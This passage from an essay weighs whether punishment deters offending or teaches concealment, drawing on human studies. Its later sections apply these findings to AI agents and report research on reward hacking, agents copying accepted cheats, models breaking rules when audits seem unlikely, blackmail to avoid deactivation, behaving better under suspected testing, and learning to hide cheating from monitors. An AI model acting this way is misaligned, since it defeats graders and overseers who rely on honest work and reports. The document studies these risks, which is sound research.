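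The rating changed because of a larger trial, reported in *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016). Researchers randomly assigned over 1,500 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE or ordinary probation. Arrests were largely similar in the two groups, and HOPE did not reduce convictions or revocations overall. In two of the four places, courts revoked probation more often under HOPE. A trial of a similar programme in Delaware also found no fall in arrests.

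Poor execution is an unlikely explanation, because evaluators rated the four sites' running of the programme as very good to excellent. Steven Alm, the judge who started HOPE, may have had a personal influence in Hawaii that is harder to copy than a schedule of drug tests. Ordinary probation may also have been laxer there. If courts had been punishing 10% of violations in Hawaii and 50% elsewhere, a programme that punished 90% would have changed much more in Hawaii.

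HOPE punished failed drug tests and missed appointments, but the trials measured its success largely by arrests for new crimes. Someone who learns that a failed test always leads to jail learns little about the risk of being caught for burglary. The program would therefore reduce arrests only if its effect spread from one kind of rule-breaking to another, perhaps because people who use fewer drugs commit fewer crimes. That may have happened in Hawaii but not in the other states.

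Closer monitoring can find more violations even when people commit fewer, so the higher revocation rates don't show that HOPE made people behave worse. In *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage*, the National Institute of Justice reports that the researchers warned against treating the trial as proof that all such programmes fail. But drug tests and appointments don't directly make the police more likely to detect new crimes, so closer monitoring can't as easily explain why arrests didn't fall.

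## Does being caught teach people to stop or to hide it better?

Being caught can teach people to stop or to hide the offense better, and records of arrests and fines usually can't show which. A driver who gets a ticket from a speed camera learns something about the chance of detection, but she also learns where the camera is. She may slow down everywhere or only near that camera. Either way she gets no more tickets there, so anyone who counts tickets will conclude that the first one stopped her from speeding.

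### Stop, carry on or hide

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, model this choice for Chilean market vendors who sell fish illegally. A vendor gains B from selling, pays a fine F if inspectors catch her, and puts the chance of an inspection at E. She can also pay a cost C to hide the fish, which saves her from the fine in a share g of inspections. Her expected gain is

selling openly: B − E × F

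selling in hiding: B − E × (1 − g) × F − C

stopping: 0.

Hiding is better than selling openly if E is above C/(gF), and better than stopping if E is below (B − C)/((1 − g)F). Both conditions can hold only if g is greater than C/B, so hiding has to work often enough to justify its cost. The table shows her best choice when she gains 10 from selling, the fine is 50 and hiding costs 2.

| How often hiding works (g) | Sells openly if E is | Hides if E is | Stops if E is |
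|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | up to 20% | never | above 20% |
| 50% | up to 8% | 8% to 32% | above 32% |
| 80% | up to 5% | 5% to 80% | above 80% |

Suppose hiding the fish works only 10% of the time, and being inspected raises the seller's estimate of the chance of an inspection from 15% to 25%. If she learns nothing else, she stops selling. If she also sees how the inspectors search and can now fool them half the time, she hides the fish and keeps selling. She expects more inspections, but her perceived risk of a fine has fallen from 15% to 12.5% (25% × 50%).

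A larger fine can also lead to hiding. A vendor who thinks the chance of an inspection is 7%, and could fool half of the inspectors by hiding the fish, sells it openly when the fine is 50. If the fine doubles to 100, she hides the fish but keeps selling it.

In this model, inspections can only make hiding easier, but the police also learn from catching someone. For *Strategies to avoid arrest*, Johnson and Natarajan (1995) interviewed over 120 crack sellers and low-level distributors in New York and found that they were much less successful at avoiding arrest once the police had detected them. So g may fall for an offender the police already know.

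### Illegal fish in Chile

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak tested the model in 2015, during a one-month ban on selling hake, an overfished species. Chile's fisheries agency inspected 83 randomly chosen groups of market vendors, out of 106, and fined offenders $200, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers also sent mystery shoppers, who asked for hake even when none was on display.

Inspections alone lowered the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points, compared with markets that had no inspections. The share selling any hake, including fish that vendors hid or passed off as legally caught, fell by 13.0 points, but the margin of error was about 17 points either way, so this fall could be due to chance. A separate campaign asking shoppers not to buy hake lowered both shares by about 13 points. The campaign gave vendors no new reason to hide fish from inspectors, so the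 contrast suggests that some inspected vendors hid fish. But the estimate for total sales under inspections is too uncertain to tell how much of the fall in open sales was concealment.

The timing of inspections had a clearer effect. Unpredictable visits reduced all hake sales by 19.2 points, and predictable ones by only 6.0. The vendors moved between markets on fixed days, so those who knew the inspectors' schedule could sell on other days. Because the shoppers also asked for hidden fish, the 19.2-point fall is good evidence that many vendors stopped selling hake rather than hiding it, at least during the ban.

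Visiting more than once a week seemed less effective than visiting weekly (a fall of 7.0 points against 16.2). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that vendors learned to avoid fines more quickly when visits were frequent. This fits their model, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Restrictive deterrence

Criminologists call it restrictive deterrence when people keep offending but do so less often, or more cautiously, to lower their risk of punishment. The sociologist Jack Gibbs introduced the term in 1975. Under his definition, as quoted in *The Paradoxical Impact of Criminal Sanctions* (Ekland-Olson, Lieb and Zurcher, 1984), tactics for avoiding detection count only if they make offences less frequent.

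The criminologist Bruce Jacobs, who interviewed 40 active crack dealers in the 1990s, extended the term "restrictive deterrence" to include what he called "skills for evasion". *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses* (2021) explains that he distinguished committing fewer offences from making each one harder to detect. Under his definition, a dealer is restrictively deterred if she sells as much as before but chooses her customers more carefully.

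Jacobs and Michael Cherbonneau later interviewed 35 active car thieves. The thieves chose cars carefully and tried to look like ordinary drivers, and some fled if the police tried to stop them. But Jacobs and Cherbonneau found no systematic difference between the answers of thieves who had been arrested before and those who hadn't. The thieves may have learned caution from other people or thought ahead, so their precautions don't show that arrest teaches people to hide their crimes.

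Interviews with active offenders also leave out everyone who has stopped. If arrest makes 60 out of 100 dealers quit and the other 40 more careful, a researcher who interviews active dealers will meet only the careful ones. *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses* reviewed 34 studies, most of them based on interviews. It found that dealers learn from their own failures and from gossip about other people's, but it called for more research on what they do after an arrest.

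*No change is a good change?* (Gallupe, Bouchard and Caulkins, 2011) examined what happens after an arrest, using 26,819 records of drug arrests in South Australia. Offenders who changed their behaviour, for example by moving to a new location or switching to a more or less serious drug, were arrested again sooner than those who didn't. Gallupe and colleagues suggest that this was because they were entering unfamiliar markets. The exception was people repeatedly arrested for growing cannabis, who went longer before their next arrest if they moved and grew more plants.

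Time to rearrest is a poor measure of deterrence, as the growers show. A longer gap between arrests would normally look like an improvement, but these growers had increased their production. The finding that change leads to faster rearrest is also uncertain, because a change appears in arrest records only when the police make another arrest. Someone who changed her methods and was never caught again would look the same in these records as someone who quit.

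### Compliance only where someone checks

In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority sent almost 8,000 notices to firms that had reported less revenue than their customers' records and other sources implied. The notices showed firms which part of their tax returns the authority could check. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, found that only 11% to 19% of firms in each round filed a corrected return. Most of the others carried on as before, perhaps because they doubted that the authority would punish them.

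When the notice stated the missing amount, firms that raised their reported revenue added an average of 93 cents for each missing dollar. But across all rounds, they also added 96 cents of costs for each extra dollar of revenue. A firm that had left out $100,000 would typically report $93,000 more revenue and about $89,000 more costs, so its taxable profit would rise by only about $4,000. When the notice didn't state the amount, firms added only 36 cents of revenue per missing dollar. They seem to have admitted little more than they thought the authority already knew.

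Some of the added costs may have been real. A firm that forgot to report a batch of sales might also have forgotten what it spent on them. The authority also looked more closely at firms with low profit rates, so some firms that hid revenue had a reason to hide costs too. Carrillo and colleagues doubt that honest mistakes explain most of the pattern. Over a quarter of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue, and firms often put the new costs in categories that are hard to verify, such as "Other Administrative Costs". Either way, looking only at revenue would have greatly overstated the improvement.

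Compliance can also depend on whether a day is monitored. The US Environmental Protection Agency measures particulate pollution at many sites only one day in six, and publishes the schedule in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days. The air around these sites contained 1.6% less particulate pollution on monitored days, and over 7% less when a county had recently come close to the legal limit. Zou found no such gap at sites with daily monitoring, or after a site's monitor was retired.

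Local governments may have contributed to this gap. On days when the EPA was measuring, they were 10% more likely to issue warnings asking people to pollute less. The gap seems to come from cleaner air on monitored days rather than dirtier air on other days, so monitoring did reduce pollution, but only on those days. Counties with large gaps were more likely to have been penalised before. Punishment may have taught them to time their efforts to the monitoring schedule, but they also had more pollution and so more reason to worry about the limit.

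The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found a larger gap at sites that operate one day in three, where pollution was about 9% higher on days without monitoring. Unlike Zou, it also found a gap at daily sites, where pollution was about 4% higher when they were offline. It did not find that anyone at a particular site had acted deliberately. The office advised the EPA to restrict access to the monitoring schedule and to check its monitors against independent measurements, and the EPA agreed.

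### Learning in custody, labelling and defiance

Custody gives offenders time to learn from one another. A 2009 study by the economists Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson and the legal scholar David Pozen looked at young people in juvenile facilities in Florida. For several kinds of crime, those who had committed the crime before were more likely to commit it again after release if they had been held with others who had also committed it. There was little sign that people took up new kinds of crime. The study compared people held in the same facility at different times, so differences between facilities can't easily explain the result. But it measured reoffending from official records, so if the young people also taught one another how to avoid arrest, crime increased more than the records show.

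Punishment can also increase crime without teaching anyone new skills. According to labelling theory, an arrest marks a person as a criminal, which can make her lose jobs and law-abiding friends and push her towards other offenders. Ekland-Olson and colleagues saw a similar effect from fear of arrest among 34 drug dealers they followed in Texas over six years. The dealers avoided strangers and relied on a small circle of other dealers, which limited how much they sold but drew them further into a criminal way of life.

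Being labelled an offender can also lead to more arrests without any change in behaviour, because the police may watch known offenders more closely. Official records can therefore make punishment look harmful when it has no effect, or effective when offenders are just hiding their crimes better.

In *Attacking Crime*, Sherman (1992) concluded that police action can reduce crime, increase it or make no difference, depending on the circumstances. He later proposed that people who think a punishment is unfair and have weak ties to those around them may respond with defiance and offend more. Such people could offend more even if they believe the risk of being caught has gone up, so more offending after an arrest doesn't show that perceived risk has fallen.

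### Telling stopping from hiding

A reconviction rate can't distinguish people who have stopped offending from people who are hiding it. UNSW (2024) describes a study of 30,020 cases of drug trafficking in New South Wales. DB Recovery Resources' *Australia*, a summary of the study, reports that half of "typical" traffickers have no further contact with the criminal justice system after release. That figure would be the same if half of these traffickers stopped and the authorities caught all the others, or if only one in ten stopped and the authorities caught five out of every nine who carried on.

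To tell these apart, a researcher needs a measure of offending that doesn't depend on whether the authorities detect it. There are several options, each with its own weakness:

- **Independent observation**, such as satellites or mystery shoppers, works well if offenders don't know about it or can't avoid it.
- **Victims' reports** count burglaries whether or not the police find the burglar. They rarely show who did it, so they are better for comparing towns than for following one person after an arrest. They are little use for drug dealing or tax evasion, where no victim is likely to call the police.
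- **Offenders' own reports** cover undetected crimes, but someone who has just been arrested may be less willing to admit to them.
- **Random checks** stop people from complying only on certain days, but not from hiding things the inspector can't find.

A random check needs to cover more than the original inspection did, or use a different method. If Ecuador had checked the revenue of randomly chosen firms after sending its notices, many that had corrected their returns would have passed, even if the new costs they reported were false.

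The Czech speeding study passes this test because its cameras recorded every trip. Ticketed drivers really did speed less in the town, though they may have behaved differently on other roads. The Californian study of random workplace inspections also does fairly well. Firms could have hidden some injuries, but their costs for compensating injured workers fell too, and workers can claim compensation even if an inspector hasn't found a hazard. The mystery shoppers' results in Chile also pass the test and show a real fall in sales when inspections were unpredictable.

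Lochner found that young men reported committing less crime after an arrest. Because the finding uses their own reports, it doesn't depend on the police catching them again. It is weaker evidence that the arrest caused the drop, because they may have been about to slow down anyway.

Several other results don't clearly show whether people stopped or hid it better. The HOPE probation trials relied largely on new arrests, so they could have missed a rise or fall in undetected crime. The fall in violations between a factory's first and second safety inspections could partly reflect managers learning what inspectors look for, but injuries also fell, so that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The rise in reported income after a tax audit shows that people paid more tax, but not how much income they still hid.

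## What do these findings imply for AI agents that learn how often they are caught?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks such as writing software with little human direction. Some agents reward hack, which means they score well by exploiting flaws in how a grader checks their work instead of doing the task. Graders and monitors catch only some of this cheating, so agents, like drivers, have sometimes been caught and sometimes escaped detection. Whether the human findings apply to agents depends on how they learn about these outcomes.

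### Training, memory and reading

Training can change an agent without giving it any belief about risk. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. A training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring actions more likely. Ways of cheating that score well become more common, and those the grader catches and penalises become rarer.

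An agent can also learn while its weights stay fixed, from results it sees during a task, in its own notes, or in a record it shares with other agents. It may also read about oversight, for example in instructions that mention random audits.

| How the agent learns | Closest parallel | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Training adjusts its weights | A rat sometimes gets a shock when it presses a lever for food | All copies of the model share the lesson |
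| It sees past results | A driver remembers her own tickets and hears about her colleagues' | The lesson can disappear with the conversation |
| It reads about oversight | A taxpayer reads the official audit rate | The agent may take the text for a test |

Luck matters much less when copies of an AI model learn from shared results. If 1,000 people each commit one offence with a 1% risk of detection, about 990 escape and 10 are caught, and each person learns only from their own result. If 1,000 copies of an AI model do the same in training, all 1,000 results adjust the same weights. In Lochner's model, active offenders are optimistic because lucky offenders come to feel safe and continue while unlucky ones give up. That selection doesn't occur within a single AI model.

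Copies of an AI agent also share the consequences of getting caught. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a family of copies that all follow the same policy and face the same situation. Having more copies doesn't make the family safer, because one bad choice can eliminate them all. Police who stop a driver can't arrest everyone else who thinks the same way, but a developer that catches one copy cheating can withdraw every copy.

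An agent's weights often stay frozen after release. If someone catches it cheating today, it will behave the same way tomorrow unless the detection goes into its memory or the developer trains it again. Specific deterrence may therefore not occur, and escaping detection doesn't make a frozen agent bolder.

A fine also makes a taxpayer poorer, which might make her more careful or tempt her to win the money back. An agent normally doesn't carry losses into its next task, so it has no such wealth effect. But Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, found that reinforcement learning can make a model chase a visible balance or score, even at the expense of its real task. An agent that sees its penalties in such a balance or score might try to make up its losses, though their result doesn't show this.

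### When does cheating pay?

Suppose undetected cheating earns g points more than honest work, and detected cheating earns L points less. If the chance of detection is p, cheating pays on average when (1 − p)g is greater than pL, or

p < g/(g + L).

If the loss from being caught (L) equals the gain from cheating undetected (g), an agent benefits on average from cheating when the detection rate is below 50%. If L is 99 times as large as g, it benefits only when the rate is below 1%.

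Both g and L depend on how well the agent could do honestly. Suppose a passed test earns one point, while a failed test or a detected cheat earns nothing. An agent that would pass 60% of the time by honest work gains 0.4 points on average by cheating undetected (g) and loses 0.6 if the grader catches it (L), so cheating earns more on average when the detection rate is below 40%. If the task has no honest solution, g is 1 and L is zero, and cheating earns more at any detection rate below 100%. To deter cheating on such tasks, a grader has to score a detected cheat lower than an honest failure.

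Training doesn't apply this pressure evenly. If a model cheats in a share x of its attempts, the simplest training rule pushes it towards cheating with an average force proportional to

x(1 − x)[(1 − p)g − pL].

A negative value pushes the model towards honesty. The push is about 25 times as strong when the model cheats half the time as when it cheats 1% of the time. A model that never cheats gets no push in either direction, much as people who never offend get no evidence of their own about the risk. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* shows similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model's early habits affect what training settles on.

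People act on their own estimate of the risk, but p in this formula is the actual detection rate. The average training update would be the same even if the model had a completely wrong belief about the grader, or none.

The formula predicts an agent's choices less reliably once the agent has been trained. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) found that language-model agents systematically depart from payoff-sensitive behaviour in standard economic games, for instance by cooperating too much. An agent may therefore cheat or stay honest even when the other choice has a higher expected payoff.

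### What undetected cheating teaches in training

Training programs usually adjust the weights after a batch of attempts. If the grader detects 1% of cheating, it will miss every instance in 53% of batches with 64 cheating attempts (0.99⁶⁴). In those batches, cheating looks like a reliable way to score well.

Suppose cheating gains 1 point if undetected and loses 199 if detected. At a detection rate of 1%, cheating loses 1 point on average. But if batches are small enough that most contain no detected cheating, most of them still push the model towards it. The large penalty in the other batches can offset this only if the training program applies it in full. If the program caps penalties at 20 points to keep training stable, cheating gains about 0.8 points on average, and the model learns to cheat.

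A detection rate of 20% with a loss of 9 points has the same average loss but avoids this problem, because the chance that all 64 attempts go undetected is less than one in a million. Frequent small penalties may therefore work better than rare large ones, as they do for people, but for a different reason. People give rare punishments too little weight when they choose, whereas here, when penalties are rare, most batches contain no punishment.

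Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this with small language models. During training, a flawed reward model scored their answers. Random audits replaced some of these scores with more accurate ones and imposed a fine if the original score was much too high. Wang and colleagues varied how often audits happened, and adjusted the fine so that the chance of an audit multiplied by the fine stayed constant. Other models then judged whether training had improved the answers.

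| Chance of an audit | Relative size of the fine | Judges preferred the answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | About 71% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Almost all of the improvement came between audit rates of 2% and 5%. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the advantage of frequent audits to how unevenly rare, large fines train the models, since a few fined answers dominate each adjustment. Frequent audits also gave the models more accurate scores to learn from. When 5% of answers were audited but none were fined, judges preferred the trained answers 68.0% of the time, so better scores could explain about a third of the improvement at that audit rate.

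The rare fines partly deterred the models from exploiting the reward model. The share of the gain in score that reflected no real improvement fell from 41% to 20%, but the models' answers hardly got better. These models are tiny by current standards, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to leading ones.

The same experiments show that escaping detection is not enough to make a behaviour more common. Neither of the two reward models detected when an answer repeated a user's mistake, but neither scored such answers higher, and training did not make them more common. One reward model gave higher scores to confident details. Models trained with it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% to 95% before training. A person who gets away with an offence learns that it was safe this time, even if she gained little from it, whereas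 training makes an undetected cheat more common only if it scores better than the alternatives.

Models can find such cheats without instruction. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, which models often learned to exploit for reward during training.

Training can also spread habits that merely accompany cheating. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests whether the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, can track such changes. In its simplest demonstration, traits that accompanied higher scores became more common even though the grader did not reward them directly. For example, if a model tended to give vague explanations when it cheated, undetected cheating could make its explanations vaguer in general.

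It is less clear whether a model that learns to cheat becomes worse in other ways. A 2025 Anthropic study found that models that learned to cheat in the company's real coding tasks also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious actors. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found that models trained only with reinforcement learning also cheated, but without such severe effects.

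### Can training produce beliefs about the grader?

A language model may have read a great deal about graders and how developers use them, whereas a rat doesn't know who controls the shocks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model behaves the same as an honest one as long as the grader rewards honesty.

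To tell them apart, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on made-up documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy got documents with the two preferences reversed. They then gave both copies coding tasks that the models could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

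| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

More training widened the gap from 16 points to 78, making the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader wanted. In another test, Højmark and colleagues compared an ordinary model with a version trained to cheat. Beliefs about the grader shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 points and the cheating version's by 86.

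These results make it more plausible that the perceived risk of punishment could affect an AI agent's behaviour. But the documents described what the grader rewarded, not how often it caught cheating, and a model could respond to information about rewards without responding to information about detection. The versions of o3 also had no safety training, so released models may react less.

The trend may arise because working out what the grader rewards is useful in many tasks, while any particular cheat works in only a few. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a general framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training.

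### Seeing another agent caught

People who know others who get away with an offence tend to offend more, but this may be partly because similar people befriend one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, avoided this problem in most of 17 experiments by choosing what each agent saw. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. They were told not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

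When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison alone could exaggerate the effect, because the cheats came from the teams themselves. A problem that is easy to cheat on would produce both more recorded cheats and more later cheating. In a later experiment, Vaid planted the cheats instead. One accepted cheat raised the share of cheaters from 44% to 96% for the same model, from 9% to 86% for a second and from 17% to 58% for a third. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so the tendency to copy cheats varies greatly between models.

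Catching the teammate only partly reduced copying. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalized cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats also cheated. Both rates are far above the 7% for agents working alone.

The agents were probably learning more than the risk of detection. A driver who hears about a colleague's ticket already knows how to speed, so she learns only about enforcement. An agent that sees a rejected cheat may also learn how to cheat. When Vaid showed agents a working cheat without indicating who had written it or whether it had succeeded, the number that cheated rose from 4 out of 60 to 12 out of 60. In this respect, a shared record of rejected cheats resembles a juvenile facility, where young offenders can learn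 from one another. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

Agents may also treat acceptance as permission rather than as evidence of low risk. In their written reasoning, they often cited the earlier acceptance as their reason for copying. When given one sentence stating that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. An agent could respond in these ways without estimating its chance of being caught. As with the students who watched other people evade tax, the agents may just have copied what seemed normal.

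The effect depended heavily on what the agent could still see. When agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An arrest seems to lose much of its effect on a person's perceived risk of punishment within a year, but most of the effect on agents disappeared as soon as the conversation ended.

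Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by warning others early. In networks of 256 agents, three rounds after the first cheat could spread, 30% of agents were cheating if the honest agents stayed silent and 12% if they posted warnings. But in a separate experiment, 82% of agents cheated when a warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% when the same warning came without an acceptance.

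Bad behaviour has spread similarly outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs, on a platform that automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Other agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which bad behaviour also seems to have spread among agents, through a message board. But the agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. As with surveys of people who choose their own friends, this makes it hard to tell whether the agents influenced each other or were already alike.

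### Reading that an audit is unlikely

Telling an agent about weak enforcement can make it less honest than telling it nothing. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked 12 language models to choose a toner cartridge supplier for a company. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

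When the instructions stated the rule without mentioning a penalty, ten of the models complied every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, five models still complied every time, but compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4.

Buying from the cheaper supplier breaks the rule but saves $2,400, exactly the amount of the fine, so the company would break even if an audit were certain and save money otherwise. With a fine of $4,800, breaking the rule would save money on average if the audit rate were below 50%. But nearly all the models complied when no fine was mentioned, even though breaking the rule would have saved the same $2,400. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because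 they saw the fine as a price.

The models may also have assumed that the rule was well enforced until they read that audits were unlikely. Accurate information can lower the perceived risk of detection among people who overestimate it, and perhaps it does the same for language models. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the models read about the low chance of an audit and the fine in the same statement. A researcher could distinguish them by mentioning an unlikely audit without giving the size of the fine.

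Telling AI agents that an audit is more likely can deter harmful behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* used a fictional scenario in which models facing deactivation can blackmail the person responsible. When the chance of an audit given in the instructions rose from 0% to 95%, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points in the three models tested. Stating that other people or other copies of the agent would suffer as a result had no consistent effect.

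These findings fit the results of the toner experiment. A model can behave better when told that the audit rate is 95% than when told it is 0%, and telling it that an audit is unlikely can make it behave worse than saying nothing about audits. An authority that can honestly announce frequent audits of its agents should probably do so, but one that audits rarely may do better to state the rule without giving the odds of an audit.

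### When the agent thinks it is being tested

Unlike people in a tax game, who know that they are in an experiment, a language model may have to infer whether it is being tested. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. When researchers in the blackmail study told the models that the scenario was an evaluation, Claude Opus 4 hardly changed its behaviour, DeepSeek's R1 did less harm, and Claude Sonnet 4 improved as much as it did when an audit was very likely.

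A model that behaves well only when the situation looks like a test resembles the local governments in the United States that had cleaner air on days when federal monitors were running. In both cases, a test shows how well the subject can behave but may be a poor guide to how it behaves the rest of the time.

This also makes stated audit rates hard to study. A model may take an unusual statement about audits as a sign that it is being tested, and respond to that instead of to the stated rate. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues put their claims into training documents rather than the instructions. When they stated a grader's preference openly, some models treated it as a trap.

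### Which human findings carry over?

The most useful human finding for training AI agents is probably that frequent detection works better than rare, severe penalties. Both the arithmetic and the audit experiment support this, although people and training programs respond differently to rare penalties. Experiments also give good evidence that several models copy others who get away with cheating, but at least part of this effect seems to come from permission and from learning how to cheat.

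AI agents could plausibly commit the gambler's fallacy only in some circumstances. Language models learn from human writing and reproduce some patterns of human judgment, so an agent that sees that it was recently caught might conclude that it is unlikely to be caught again. But adjusting an agent's weights after a penalty involves no prediction about the next audit. It makes the penalised action less likely, so the fallacy can't explain a rise in cheating in an agent that learns only this way.

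Whether an agent with a memory underweights rare detections could depend on how much of its record it uses. People seem to recall only a few past outcomes when they choose, but an agent may have access to its complete record. If it uses the whole record, it should react to a 2% detection rate much as Bayes' rule requires. If it relies mostly on the last few entries, it will usually see no detections and may cheat too often.

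For now, loss repair, emotional reactions to being audited, and the effects of a criminal record on jobs and friendships apply to AI agents only by analogy. An agent might behave similarly, especially if it has a visible balance to protect, but without the causes that produce the behaviour in people.

### An experiment that could decide

A researcher could give a series of harmless tasks to agents that have a memory and can cheat on the tasks, and detect some of the cheating at random. All the agents should know from the start how to cheat, so that they learn only about the risk when they are caught. Some would know that the chance of detection is 10%, while others would have to learn it.

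After being caught, an agent that knows and believes the odds of detection should not change its estimate of them, while an agent that has to learn the odds should raise its estimate. If either kind of agent lowers its estimate, that would suggest the gambler's fallacy. Researchers should ask only half of the agents for their estimates, because asking could change how the agents behave.

A researcher could give every agent a memory of 20 cheating attempts with one detection, placing the detection first for some agents and last for others. This test would be nearly impossible with people. An agent that follows Bayes' rule and believes the risk is constant should treat the two memories alike. If agents whose detection came last cheat less than the others, they are giving recent events extra weight, and if they cheat more, they may think another detection is unlikely for a while. A third group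 with no such memory would show whether the detection deters cheating or the 19 escapes outweigh it.

The researcher would also need to record all cheating, including what the monitor misses, just as the Czech cameras recorded every trip. Vaid cites research showing that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach models to hide it rather than stop.
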